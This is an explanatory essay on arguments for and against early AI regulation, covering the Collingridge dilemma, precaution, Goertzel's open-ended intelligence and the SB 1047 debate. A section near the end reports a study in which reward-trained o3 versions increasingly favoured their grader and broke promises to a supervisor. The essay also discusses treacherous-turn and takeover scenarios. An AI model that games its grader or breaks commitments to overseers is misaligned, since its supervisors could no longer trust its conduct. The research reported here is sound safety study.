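# Premature or excessive AI regulation as a threat to open-ended development

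## What the objection to early AI regulation claims

The objection to early AI regulation is that binding rules can do lasting damage if they arrive before people understand the technology. Binding rules are legal duties backed by penalties, unlike the voluntary commitments AI companies make about their own conduct. Philosophers, economists and policy writers have each made versions of the objection. Most of them focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and worry that law could stop intelligence and technology from developing in ways they otherwise would. Critics reply that some of the harms advanced AI might cause would be irreversible, that laws take years to prepare, and that waiting also has lasting effects.

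AI-specific laws are recent. California passed a law on undisclosed bots in 2018, Illinois passed one on AI-scored job interviews in 2019, and the European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021. Carvão, Adler and colleagues note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) that American legislatures have introduced hundreds of AI bills over the last few years, with little agreement on what good ones look like.

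### Too early, too heavy, wrongly aimed

People who object to these laws often run three complaints together, although it is possible to hold any one of them without the others.

Regulation is premature when lawmakers write it before anyone knows enough about a technology to write good rules for it. Suppose lawmakers in 2005, thinking of the software they knew, had required every AI system to come with a printed list of the if-then rules it uses to make decisions. Today's language models contain no such list, so the law would either ban them or go unenforced. The EU's 2021 proposal came fairly close to this. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that the proposal ran to more than 100 pages without using the words "large language model" or "generative".

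Regulation is excessive when its burdens, including the benefits people miss out on, outweigh the harm it prevents. A law that made developers run a two-year trial on volunteers before releasing a recipe assistant would be excessive even if everyone understood recipe assistants perfectly, so waiting for more knowledge before passing it would not improve it.

Regulation is misdirected when it targets the wrong risk, the wrong actor or a poor proxy for danger. For example, if lawmakers who feared biological and chemical weapons banned every language model above a certain file size, a large translation model would become illegal while a small program that specialises in toxic molecules stayed on sale. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) call this error "regulatory mismatch" in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Their leading example is bioweapons, where they found that browsing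 Wikipedia gave pointers much like those that students in a widely reported MIT exercise had obtained from chatbots. That judgement is now dated, which shows that a rule can be judged misdirected too early. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

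Objections that AI regulation is premature, excessive or misdirected call for different remedies. A premature rule is a reason to wait, an excessive one is a reason to lighten the duty, and a misdirected one needs redrafting at once because delay would not fix it. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) argues nearly the opposite of "too early", saying that AI is already so widespread that strict rules now would mostly stop good uses, such as scientific research, and leave the wasteful and malicious ones in place. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose work is discussed in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), is sceptical of bans on AI techniques because the same technique can serve good and bad ends. He would regulate capabilities instead, which is an argument about what rules should target and leaves open when to introduce them.

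### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard statement of the timing problem comes from David Collingridge, a British historian of science, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge observed that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must both know about them and be able to change the technology. These two conditions rarely coincide. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) quotes the best-known line, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

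Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see these effects decades later, they were very hard to change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributes this difficulty to interdependence, because other technologies grow up around the first and changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts more weight on politics, because a widely used technology gains groups with an interest in keeping it.

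People on both sides cite the dilemma because it doesn't establish whether ignorance or entrenchment is the worse problem. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a framework for measuring how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, concludes from it that governments should build institutions now, while AI designs are still changing. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who advocates permissionless innovation (letting people try new technologies without asking first), objected to the same implication. He wrote in a 2018 essay that the dilemma's implicit solution is "preemptive control of new technologies while they are still young". Those who want to wait emphasize the problem of ignorance. If nobody can foresee the effects, a detailed early rule is a guess, and Carvão and colleagues warn that prescriptive mandates may lock such guesses into law.

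Laws also become entrenched, as agencies acquire budgets and established firms learn to live with rules that newcomers find hard to meet. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. This seems a better statement of the problem than the 1980 one, at least for the present dispute. The dilemma does not establish whether AI becomes entrenched faster than the law on AI, and a good deal depends on this.

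Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to correct, rather than favouring early or late regulation. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with this remedy. They list the signs by which Collingridge recognised an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI, for which developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data centres, shows at least some of these signs, and a licensing statute with no expiry date arguably does too.

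Croy objects that flexibility, the proposed remedy, costs money, and that nobody can say in the early days of a technology how much of it is worth buying. A government that could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring it either. Croy concludes that some prediction is indispensable and that most technologies allow it to some degree. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is false in its extreme form, because industrial democracies have brought many technological risks under control over the past few decades, particularly where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. It lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases, a description that fits general-purpose AI rather well.

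### Precaution, weak and strong

People who favour acting before the evidence is complete often appeal to the precautionary principle, the view that a plausible risk of serious harm justifies restriction before anyone has proved the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two paradigm texts. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains the weak form, which holds that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention where damage may be serious or irreversible. The strong form, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious or irreversible. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with the activity.

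Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle but argues that the strong form forbids every course of action, including inaction. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but keeps good drugs from patients who need them. Long and short testing both carry a risk of death, so a principle that rules out such risks rules out both. The same applies to a law that delays medical research done with AI.

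The encyclopedia also describes attempts to turn precaution into an exact decision rule. The maximin rule selects the option with the best worst case. Suppose option A yields 7 in one scenario and 6 in another, while option B yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects A because 6 is better than 5, giving up a chance at 15 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Minimax regret instead selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between a result and the best one available in the same scenario. It selects B, because choosing A risks a regret of 8 (15 minus 7) and choosing B risks a regret of only 1 (6 minus 5). Both rules sound cautious, but they select different options here because only minimax regret counts forgone benefits.

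The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin only where four conditions hold: nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the decision-makers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the options that maximin rejects could end unacceptably, and the feared outcomes are realistic. The dispute over early AI rules concerns the second and third conditions. Those who object to such rules think the gains above the minimum matter enormously, while their opponents point to outcomes that no gain could make acceptable.

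### Types of rule, from lightest to heaviest

"Regulation" covers rules that differ widely in how much they restrict developers. Disclosure rules require a developer to publish or file information about its models and how it manages their risks. Audits add a formal review of a model's performance or the company's compliance with standards, carried out by its own staff or by outsiders. Liability rules let a developer release what it likes but make it pay if harm follows. Approval before release, often called licensing, keeps a model off the market until an authority clears it. Caps and pauses are the most restrictive. A cap might limit the computation a developer may use in training, and a pause might halt some line of development. Guha and colleagues list halting language model development among the proposals that followed the 2023 bioweapons reports.

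The order is rough, since ruinous damages could be a stronger deterrent than a quick, cheap approval process. A compute threshold applies a rule to any model whose training has used more than a set amount of computation. It has no fixed place in the order because that rule could be a filing requirement or a ban.

Each type of regulation has weaknesses. Guha and colleagues warn that disclosure rules may require information that nobody can collect, and agencies may lack the staff to check what they receive. Audits are expensive and need uniform criteria and independent auditors. Liability is hard to set at the right strength. Bryan and Teodoridis explain that strong liability leads firms to experiment too little, because they pay for the harm from a risky experiment while much of the benefit goes to others. With no liability, they add, firms race to market and leave the dangers to everyone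 else. Bryan and Teodoridis would reserve advance restrictions for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable.

Critics object most strongly to requiring government approval before an AI model is released. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues that a government certificate gives false security if developers with full access to their own models cannot predict or eliminate failures. It also argues that established companies can absorb the cost of clearance much more easily than startups can. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* adds that licensing would need a dedicated agency and testing standards, which would take months if not years to establish. That delay could be a reason either to drop the idea or to start soon.

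The argument about false certificates does not apply to disclosure rules, because they involve no certification. The argument from ignorance may even favor disclosure, since disclosure produces some of the knowledge whose absence makes heavier rules premature. For roughly this reason, *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting and transparency duties as soon as possible, so that governments gain expertise without creating large barriers to innovation. But Stanford HAI notes that many concerns about licensing, including the burden on developers with fewer resources, also apply to registration, disclosure and audits.

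Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has favoured introducing different types of AI rules at different times. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California and New York in 2025. In 2026 Amodei wrote that the risks "are clearly here" and called for mandatory technical testing of frontier models, modelled on American aviation regulation. On that reasoning, an approval rule could have been premature in 2025 but appropriate in 2026, even though disclosure rules were already appropriate in 2025.

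### The objection as four premises

Development is open-ended when it has no fixed end point and its goals and forms change in ways nobody can list in advance. Some philosophers describe intelligence itself as open-ended in this sense. A rule can therefore remove possibilities that are missing from any estimate of its harms, because nobody has thought of them yet. Bryan and Teodoridis give a more modest example from nuclear power. Researchers in the 1950s were working on dozens of reactor types, but by 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors came to dominate, although contemporaries did not consider them the most promising type for either efficiency or safety.

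In full, the objection needs four premises:

1. Rules slow or divert development.
2. What is lost in this way is large.
3. The loss is hard to reverse.
4. Waiting is safer than regulating now.

The claim that rules slow or divert development is the easiest of these claims to measure. Economists can compare the amount and direction of innovation before and after a law, or between places with and without it, and the first AI laws provide some early data. Slowing and diverting are separate effects, because a rule may leave total research spending unchanged and still push all of it into one line of research.

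The size of the loss is much harder to observe, because there is no record of what an unpursued line of development would have produced. Earlier technologies provide some evidence in cases where someone later resumed abandoned work. Economists can estimate the loss of ordinary benefits, such as new medicines, but the claim about forms of intelligence that do not yet exist rests on philosophical argument and cannot be settled with data.

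Evidence on reversibility comes from the history of laws and technologies, and from analysis of lock-in, which occurs when law, markets or AI itself establish a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told the 80,000 Hours podcast of a "big concern" that society will lock itself into "some suboptimal dynamic". He has since announced, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he is moving to OpenAI to build a policy team. The International Center for Law & Economics, which also favours restraint, recommends that AI regulations carry expiry dates and mandatory reviews. If such clauses work, some of the loss would be a delay rather than permanent, and the objection would be much weaker.

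Evidence that early regulation does harm cannot by itself show that waiting is safer, because waiting may do harm too. The theoretical case for waiting rests on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Waiting is better only if the information arrives before the harm does and governments can still act on it. Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* (2026), doubts that governments will learn as they should, because rivalry between states distorts the lessons each draws from the others' experience with regulation. Researchers can use formal models to work out when waiting is better under stated assumptions, and the conduct of AI companies under few binding rules gives some idea of what happens in the meantime. Someone can accept the other three premises and still reject this one because they think an AI catastrophe would be larger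 than the loss from a bad law and even harder to reverse. The complaint about misdirected rules does not depend on this premise, because a ban that misses the dangerous models is a bad law whether or not governments should wait to pass a better one.

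## The philosophical argument from open-ended intelligence

The claim that early rules could prevent whole forms of intelligence from developing, and not just products and medicines, comes from a small philosophical literature. Its main source is *Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015), a theoretical paper from the Global Brain Institute in Brussels that proposes no policy. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel drew the policy conclusions. He leads the open-source project OpenCog and helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI that can handle any intellectual task a person can. His *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015) reviews the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, which had made the danger of advanced AI a respectable subject.

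### Intelligence without a given goal

Researchers usually define intelligence as success in achieving goals. Weinbaum and Veitas start from a well-known definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent observes its surroundings, acts on them and receives rewards according to how well the results suit its goal. A chess program is a clear example.

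Weinbaum and Veitas object that the definition takes for granted most of what needs explaining, including the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, the agent's abilities and the goal itself. Making the goal more general would not help, because an agent with a "universal goal" that covered every possible goal could never act sensibly. Whatever it did for one part of the goal would work against another. They conclude that general intelligence starts before any problem-solving, when the problems take shape.

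Weinbaum and Veitas call this process individuation, a term they take from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon for the coming into being of a distinct thing. They give the example of two people arguing. While the argument lasts, the situation is unsettled, and either person may change her mind or storm off. If they agree on something, that shared position will shape their later dealings. Nobody could have deduced it from their starting points, because it depended on what happened in the exchange. Weinbaum and Veitas think that organisms, species and institutions all form in roughly this way and never entirely finish forming. Their main example is evolution. Nobody could have stated the problem that an eye seems to solve before there were creatures that used eyes.

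Sense-making, which is individuation in the realm of thought, turns a confused situation into a world of recognisable things by drawing distinctions. Weinbaum and Veitas hold that the agent making sense forms along with these things rather than existing beforehand, and that its goals and values form in the same way. They compare this to a large market, where the same good at first sells at very different prices. The prices converge as buyers and sellers exchange information, and only a settled price can guide what people do. On this account, an agent's values result from its interactions and can keep changing. An agent may keep most of its organisation from one moment to the next and still, after enough time, become radically different.

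They also sketch a way to measure all this, with two ingredients. The first is integration, which is the sum of the uncertainties of the parts minus the uncertainty of the whole:

I(P) = ΣH(pᵢ) − H(P)

Here H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. Suppose two lamps are each on half the time. If they switch independently, integration is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. If they always match, it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Two lamps that always match are not very interesting, so Weinbaum and Veitas add operational complexity, which they describe as highest when the parts behave independently. Intelligence then needs some balance of the two. But the formula in their appendix contradicts that description, because it averages the information that one part of the system carries about the rest, which is 0 bits for the independent lamps and 1 bit for the matching ones. They call these steps preliminary, and a better formula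 may well exist. For now, though, nobody can measure how much open-ended intelligence a system has, or therefore how much of it a law removes.

### Goertzel against Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Goertzel agrees with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who led the founding of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that machines could improve themselves until they far exceed human intelligence. He also agrees that the path such machines take will be very hard to predict, and that they will probably drift away from the goals people gave them. But he rejects their claim that the likely result is the end of the human race.

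He objects that Bostrom and Yudkowsky repeatedly treat possible outcomes as probable ones. A mind picked at random from all possible minds might well be indifferent to people, but the actual machines won't be picked at random, because people will build them, teach them and live alongside them. He also thinks Bostrom says too little about how AI might protect people from other dangers, such as terrorists with engineered pathogens.

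A disagreement about what an AI is underlies this argument. Goertzel reads Bostrom and Yudkowsky as picturing a reward-maximizer, a system that always picks the action that best serves a fixed goal. He thinks this picture leaves no room for the kind of development children go through. Children come to care about fundamentally different things as they grow, rather than just getting better at obtaining what they wanted at age two. On Goertzel's account, an AI that always maximized its original goals could learn a great deal but would never develop in this way.

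Goertzel applies this idea to policy by criticizing the precautionary principle as "fundamentally closed-ended in spirit". He argues that development crosses the boundaries that precaution preserves, which always brings some risk. He imagines a caveman who warns his friends that farming could kill everybody. Goertzel says the caveman would probably have been right that it could, but that humanity did not get beyond apehood by being precautionary.

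Goertzel's most concrete objection is to restricting AGI research to a small approved group. Bostrom had discussed an international project whose scientists might have to live in physical isolation, and had noted that in principle the United Nations could sponsor a project employing one scientist. Goertzel doubts that governments could enforce such a restriction, since they already struggle to control nuclear weapons, which need special materials and have few commercial uses. He also thinks it would be dangerous if they succeeded, and quotes the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called the scheme "the highway to tyranny". Goertzel would prefer that volunteers, universities and startups develop AGI in the open. He acknowledges that he has a stake in this, since the scheme would shut down projects like OpenCog.

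The argument from open-ended intelligence goes roughly like this. Intelligence at its most general forms its own goals, and to do so it must be free to abandon old ones in ways that nobody can specify beforehand. Precautionary rules allow only what people can already show to be safe, which confines development to what they can already describe. The rules therefore shut out forms of intelligence that may matter more than anything now in existence, and no estimate of the rules' downsides will include that loss. The worry about tyranny is also serious, but it doesn't depend on this theory, because someone who thinks intelligence is only skill at achieving goals can still be afraid of handing it to a few people.

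### The proactionary principle

Goertzel's alternative to precaution comes from Max More, a philosopher of transhumanism, the movement for using technology to go beyond present human limits. More's *The Proactionary Principle* drew on a 2004 summit held by his Extropy Institute. The principle starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Decision-makers should count the opportunities lost to a restriction, treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones, and consider restricting an activity only if its possible harm is both severe and reasonably probable. Any restriction should be proportionate to the harm. The revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), adds a requirement to revisit a restriction once conditions may have changed.

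Much of this is sensible, and some of it is hard to distinguish from the weak form of precaution. A government could follow the Rio Declaration and still keep its measures proportionate and review them after a few years. Although More rejects every version of the precautionary principle, he seems to object mainly to the strong version, under which innovators must prove that their work is safe.

The proactionary principle gives conflicting guidance on advanced AI. More prioritises irreversible effects over temporary ones, which favours early action against extinction. But he also prioritises immediate threats over distant ones, more certain threats over less certain ones, and proven dangers over hypothetical ones, all of which favour waiting. He offers no rule for weighing a threat that is irreversible but uncertain. Goertzel grants that Bostrom might defend extreme measures because the possible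 impact is so large. More's preference for compensation and repair over prohibition is also hard to apply here, because extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

More does not oppose all oversight. In another article, he suggests industry standards, self-regulation and public report cards as alternatives to restriction, and asks any regulatory agencies involved to apply his principle. He fears that global regulation could spread the most restrictive country's policies to everyone.

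Goertzel has kept to his position as AI has advanced. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a pause on models beyond GPT-4, Goertzel (2023) argued in *Don’t Shut Down AI Development* that the world should open AI development up instead. Daniel Faggella, who interviews AI researchers about what should come after humanity, titled his episode with Goertzel "Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good" (*Ben Goertzel*). In October 2025 Goertzel replied to a new book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company in 2000 to persuade it to "maybe stop". Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, quotes Goertzel conceding that nobody can be certain AGI won't lead to human extinction, but calling the leap from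 there to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination". That is a fair criticism of anyone who is certain of doom, but a weaker one of someone who favours precaution because of the uncertainty.

### From the growth of a mind to a law on companies

Even if Goertzel is right about how minds develop, a law on AI companies would not necessarily stop a mind from growing. His point about children concerns an AI whose builders have fixed its goals, while most AI rules concern what the builders must do. A company that has to publish its safety tests can still give its model the same goals it would have given it anyway, whether fixed or changeable. A company can also fix a model's goals without any law requiring it to, and one that sells to banks and hospitals probably has good reason to try.

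Some laws would come much closer to what Goertzel fears. If a government allowed only systems whose developers could prove that the goals would never change, it would outlaw development in his sense. Proposals for AI with mathematical guarantees of safety exist, and Goertzel answered one in May 2024 with a post called "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". A ban goes further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Such a law would forbid a kind of mind whatever its goals and whoever built it. The argument from open-ended intelligence applies directly to a law like that, but has far less force against disclosure duties, audits or liability.

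A defender could answer that the developing intelligence is larger than any one machine. Weinbaum and Veitas count human organisations among their examples of open-ended intelligence, and Goertzel thinks AGI is emerging from a "global brain" of people, companies and computers. If so, restricting a laboratory restricts part of that intelligence.

I don't think this rescues the argument, because on that reading the law belongs to the global brain too. 

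Weinbaum and Veitas list courts alongside eyes and wings as systems that evolved to deal with a problem. They also think order arises through constraint, as agents become coordinated by limiting their own and each other's behaviour. But they consider feedback necessary, because no stable pattern develops between two agents if one changes the other and is never affected in return. Weinbaum and Veitas do not apply this to legislation, but a rule that regulators revise as they see its effects would fit their theory much better than a permanent ban. More's review trigger supports the same kind of rule.

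Goertzel's own proposals suggest that he does not oppose all constraint. He has argued for an "AGI Nanny", a temporary AI system that would protect humanity from dangerous technologies while more advanced AGI emerged at a measured pace. He admits that it would be a kind of police state, though he hopes for a compassionate one. Such a system would constrain development far more than a licensing office would. His disagreement with Bostrom is therefore partly about whom to trust with slowing development.

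Goertzel also believes that intelligence will open up routes for its own development however much people try to close them off. If he is right, restrictions cannot permanently damage open-ended development, and opponents of early regulation can no longer argue that the loss is hard to reverse. Those who fear permanent stagnation have to disagree with him here. He could still say that futile restrictions waste decades and concentrate power in the meantime, but those are ordinary harms that a government can weigh against others.

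### Whether openness is good

The argument also depends on open-ended development being worth protecting. Goertzel supports this mostly with history, pointing out that evolution was open-ended and produced human beings. But he also calls evolution "extremely cruel and wasteful" by his own ethical standards, and says he wants future development to copy its openness without copying natural selection. That is reasonable, but it means he is judging the process by human values from outside it. He therefore has no obvious ground for objecting when someone else judges a particular open-ended future to be bad and wants to prevent it.

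The theory itself is neutral on the matter. Weinbaum and Veitas give the example of a cell that mutates, loses its old stability and becomes a cancer cell as stable as a healthy one. This is as much individuation as an embryo's growth is. The caveman story has a different weakness: only the descendants of people whose gambles succeeded are around to tell it. The fact that farming did not wipe out humanity is therefore little evidence about the odds of the next gamble.

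Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. In the standard example, a highly intelligent machine devotes itself to making paperclips. If the thesis is right, there is no reason to expect a mind to arrive at good goals merely because it has developed a long way, so leaving development open does not guarantee good goals.

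Goertzel replies that mere possibility in principle is of little interest. He points out that the laws of thermodynamics permit a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody worries about this. He finds it very unlikely that a vastly superhuman mind would organise itself around a goal as stupid as making paperclips. When Goertzel asked Weinbaum about Bostrom's book, Weinbaum went further and said that competence and goals develop together and cannot seriously be separated.

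The reply has some force against confident predictions of doom, since the orthogonality thesis gives no probabilities. It does much less to show that open-ended development is safe. Even if goals and competence shape each other, the result could be a mind that has no use for people. Defenders of openness need the stronger claim that minds tend to develop towards goals humans could endorse, and neither Goertzel nor Weinbaum establishes it. Goertzel's view of competition between AGIs makes that claim harder to believe. He expects the winners to be systems that build the most powerful successors they can, without caring whether the successors share their goals. Any kindness towards humans that people had built into the early systems would then have no special protection.

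Goertzel suggests building AGIs that are intrinsically cooperative, because he thinks a system open to feedback is less likely to develop a grotesque interpretation of its first instructions. This is plausible, and researchers could test it on systems weaker than people. Goertzel suggests testing Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates only until it is strong enough to strike, in the same way. But building cooperative AGIs is also a proposal about which kinds of AI to build, so anyone who takes it seriously has accepted that some directions of development are better than others.

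Extinction raises a further difficulty, because it would end at least the human part of open-ended development. Goertzel distinguishes goals for humanity from what he calls Cosmist goals, such as the spread of life, joy and discovery through the universe by whatever minds can manage it. Someone with purely Cosmist goals might accept the end of humanity if something richer took over. Most people would not, and a legislature could hardly be expected to. But even a Cosmist has reason to fear the catastrophe Bostrom describes, in which a machine seizes control of the world and pursues one fixed goal forever, because it would leave no room for open-ended development. By Goertzel's own standard, that would be worse than almost any regulation, since people can repeal regulations.

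The value of open-endedness supports both sides, since it is a reason to avoid both permanent bans and an AI that permanently takes over. Which danger is greater depends on probabilities and on how much would be lost through delay. Bostrom modelled this trade-off in a 2026 paper on timing. Goertzel says that his preference for pursuing AGI now rests on an intuition he cannot prove, and that the opposite intuition cannot be proved either.

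### Models trained by reward

Goertzel also argues that the dangers Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe belong to reward-maximizing designs, and that they mistake the problems of one approach for problems of AI in general. In 2015 one could still hope that the most capable systems would be built some other way. Since then, frontier developers have come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Frontier models also learn by predicting text, so they are only partly products of reward.

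A model trained by reward may learn to seek reward, or it may simply learn to do the task. These are hard to tell apart because a model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to distinguish them.

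They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain style of code while the developer's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used the style in question:

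grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the grader opposes it

A large positive gap means the model favours the grader. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, the user or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

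Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew over the run. Gaps between the other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

They also tried something closer to ethics. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of broken promises:

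| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour changed when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. The belief that the grader wanted task completion did not corrupt an honest model, since the late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents. Its honesty depended on what it thought would score well, which is a poor basis for trusting it when nobody is scoring.

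The evidence is limited to a single training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. However, Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from Anthropic that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

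The study supports Goertzel's suspicion of reward, since the tendency to follow the grader grew with more reinforcement learning. Even the late version was not the single-minded maximizer of Bostrom's thought experiments, since it still broke its promise 9% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. But the study undermines using Goertzel's distinction as a reason to leave AI companies alone, because the companies that frontier AI laws cover are training their models in the way he considers dangerous. An open-ended AI that formed its values through cooperation with people might not have this problem, and a law written for reward-trained models could be misdirected if applied to it unchanged. That would be a reason to define carefully which systems a law covers.

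## The policy arguments for waiting and the replies

Most policy writers who want governments to hold back on regulating AI base their case on how little lawmakers know about the technology and what tends to happen to laws after they pass, rather than on a theory of intelligence. Several of these arguments took shape in 2024, during a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill.

### Waiting for evidence of danger

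SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans and take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. California's governor vetoed it that September. Dean Ball, who later drafted the White House's AI Action Plan, had argued against it over the summer in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an article in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

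Ball thought the bill was premature. Most of its supporters agreed that the models of the time posed no such threat, but they worried about later ones. Ball wanted to wait for clearer evidence of the danger, so that lawmakers could write rules for the most likely risks. He also expected such evidence to prompt the federal government to act, and he considered it better suited to the job than California.

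Supporters of the bill replied that by then it would be too late. Ball answered by listing what he thought they had to believe:

- Models will jump from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
- Nobody will control those models, because developers release them openly or guard them badly, or because a malicious group builds its own.
- Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

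He found the jump believable, since the damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target than on the attacker's skill. He thought a loss of control was unlikely, because companies can monitor how customers use a closed model. He did not believe governments would be indifferent. During the pandemic, American officials had taken control of much of daily life within weeks, and he thought they could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, to seize every frontier laboratory's computers.

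Ball concluded that these three beliefs were very unlikely to all be true. But suppose someone gives each an even chance and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are true is then one in eight, and most people would be willing to file many safety plans to avoid that risk of catastrophe. Waiting could also fail if governments were merely slow or clumsy, so Ball's opponents don't have to assume that governments would be indifferent.

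Before a first catastrophe there are no past cases to study, so early evidence has to come from tests and near misses, and governments need people who can interpret it. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock warn that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers. They also say that institutions are bad at anticipating exponential growth. For over a decade, for example, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

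Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, suggested passing rules slightly early so that governments could see how they worked and improve them. Ball replied that democratic governments are meant to be reactive. He makes an exception for well-defined threats, such as quantum computers breaking today's encryption, where engineers already know roughly what to build. He thinks AI as a whole is too uncertain to regulate in advance. Future models might learn new skills by keeping far more text in view, which would change little for regulators, or by constantly updating their own weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour), which would require quite different oversight.

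Events in 2026 partly tested Ball's argument. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned out to have found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock point out that releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* reports that by late June the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's newest model, Fable, and that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that officials had imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice.

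Ball was right that the government would react, but he complained that nobody, including officials, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* adds that the White House had no specific authority to block a release, and attributes the episode to the lack of actual regulation.

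The evidence therefore arrived too late for the government to act on it well, though it could still act. This weakens the 2024 argument that waiting would produce better rules. It also suggests that delay can lead to excessive regulation. Ball says the AI policy community had talked for three years about informing the government early so that it wouldn't overreact later. In his defence, SB 1047 was a state bill and would not have given federal officials a safety standard. He also told Wiblin that, as of late 2025, no catastrophe had occurred that the bill would have prevented.

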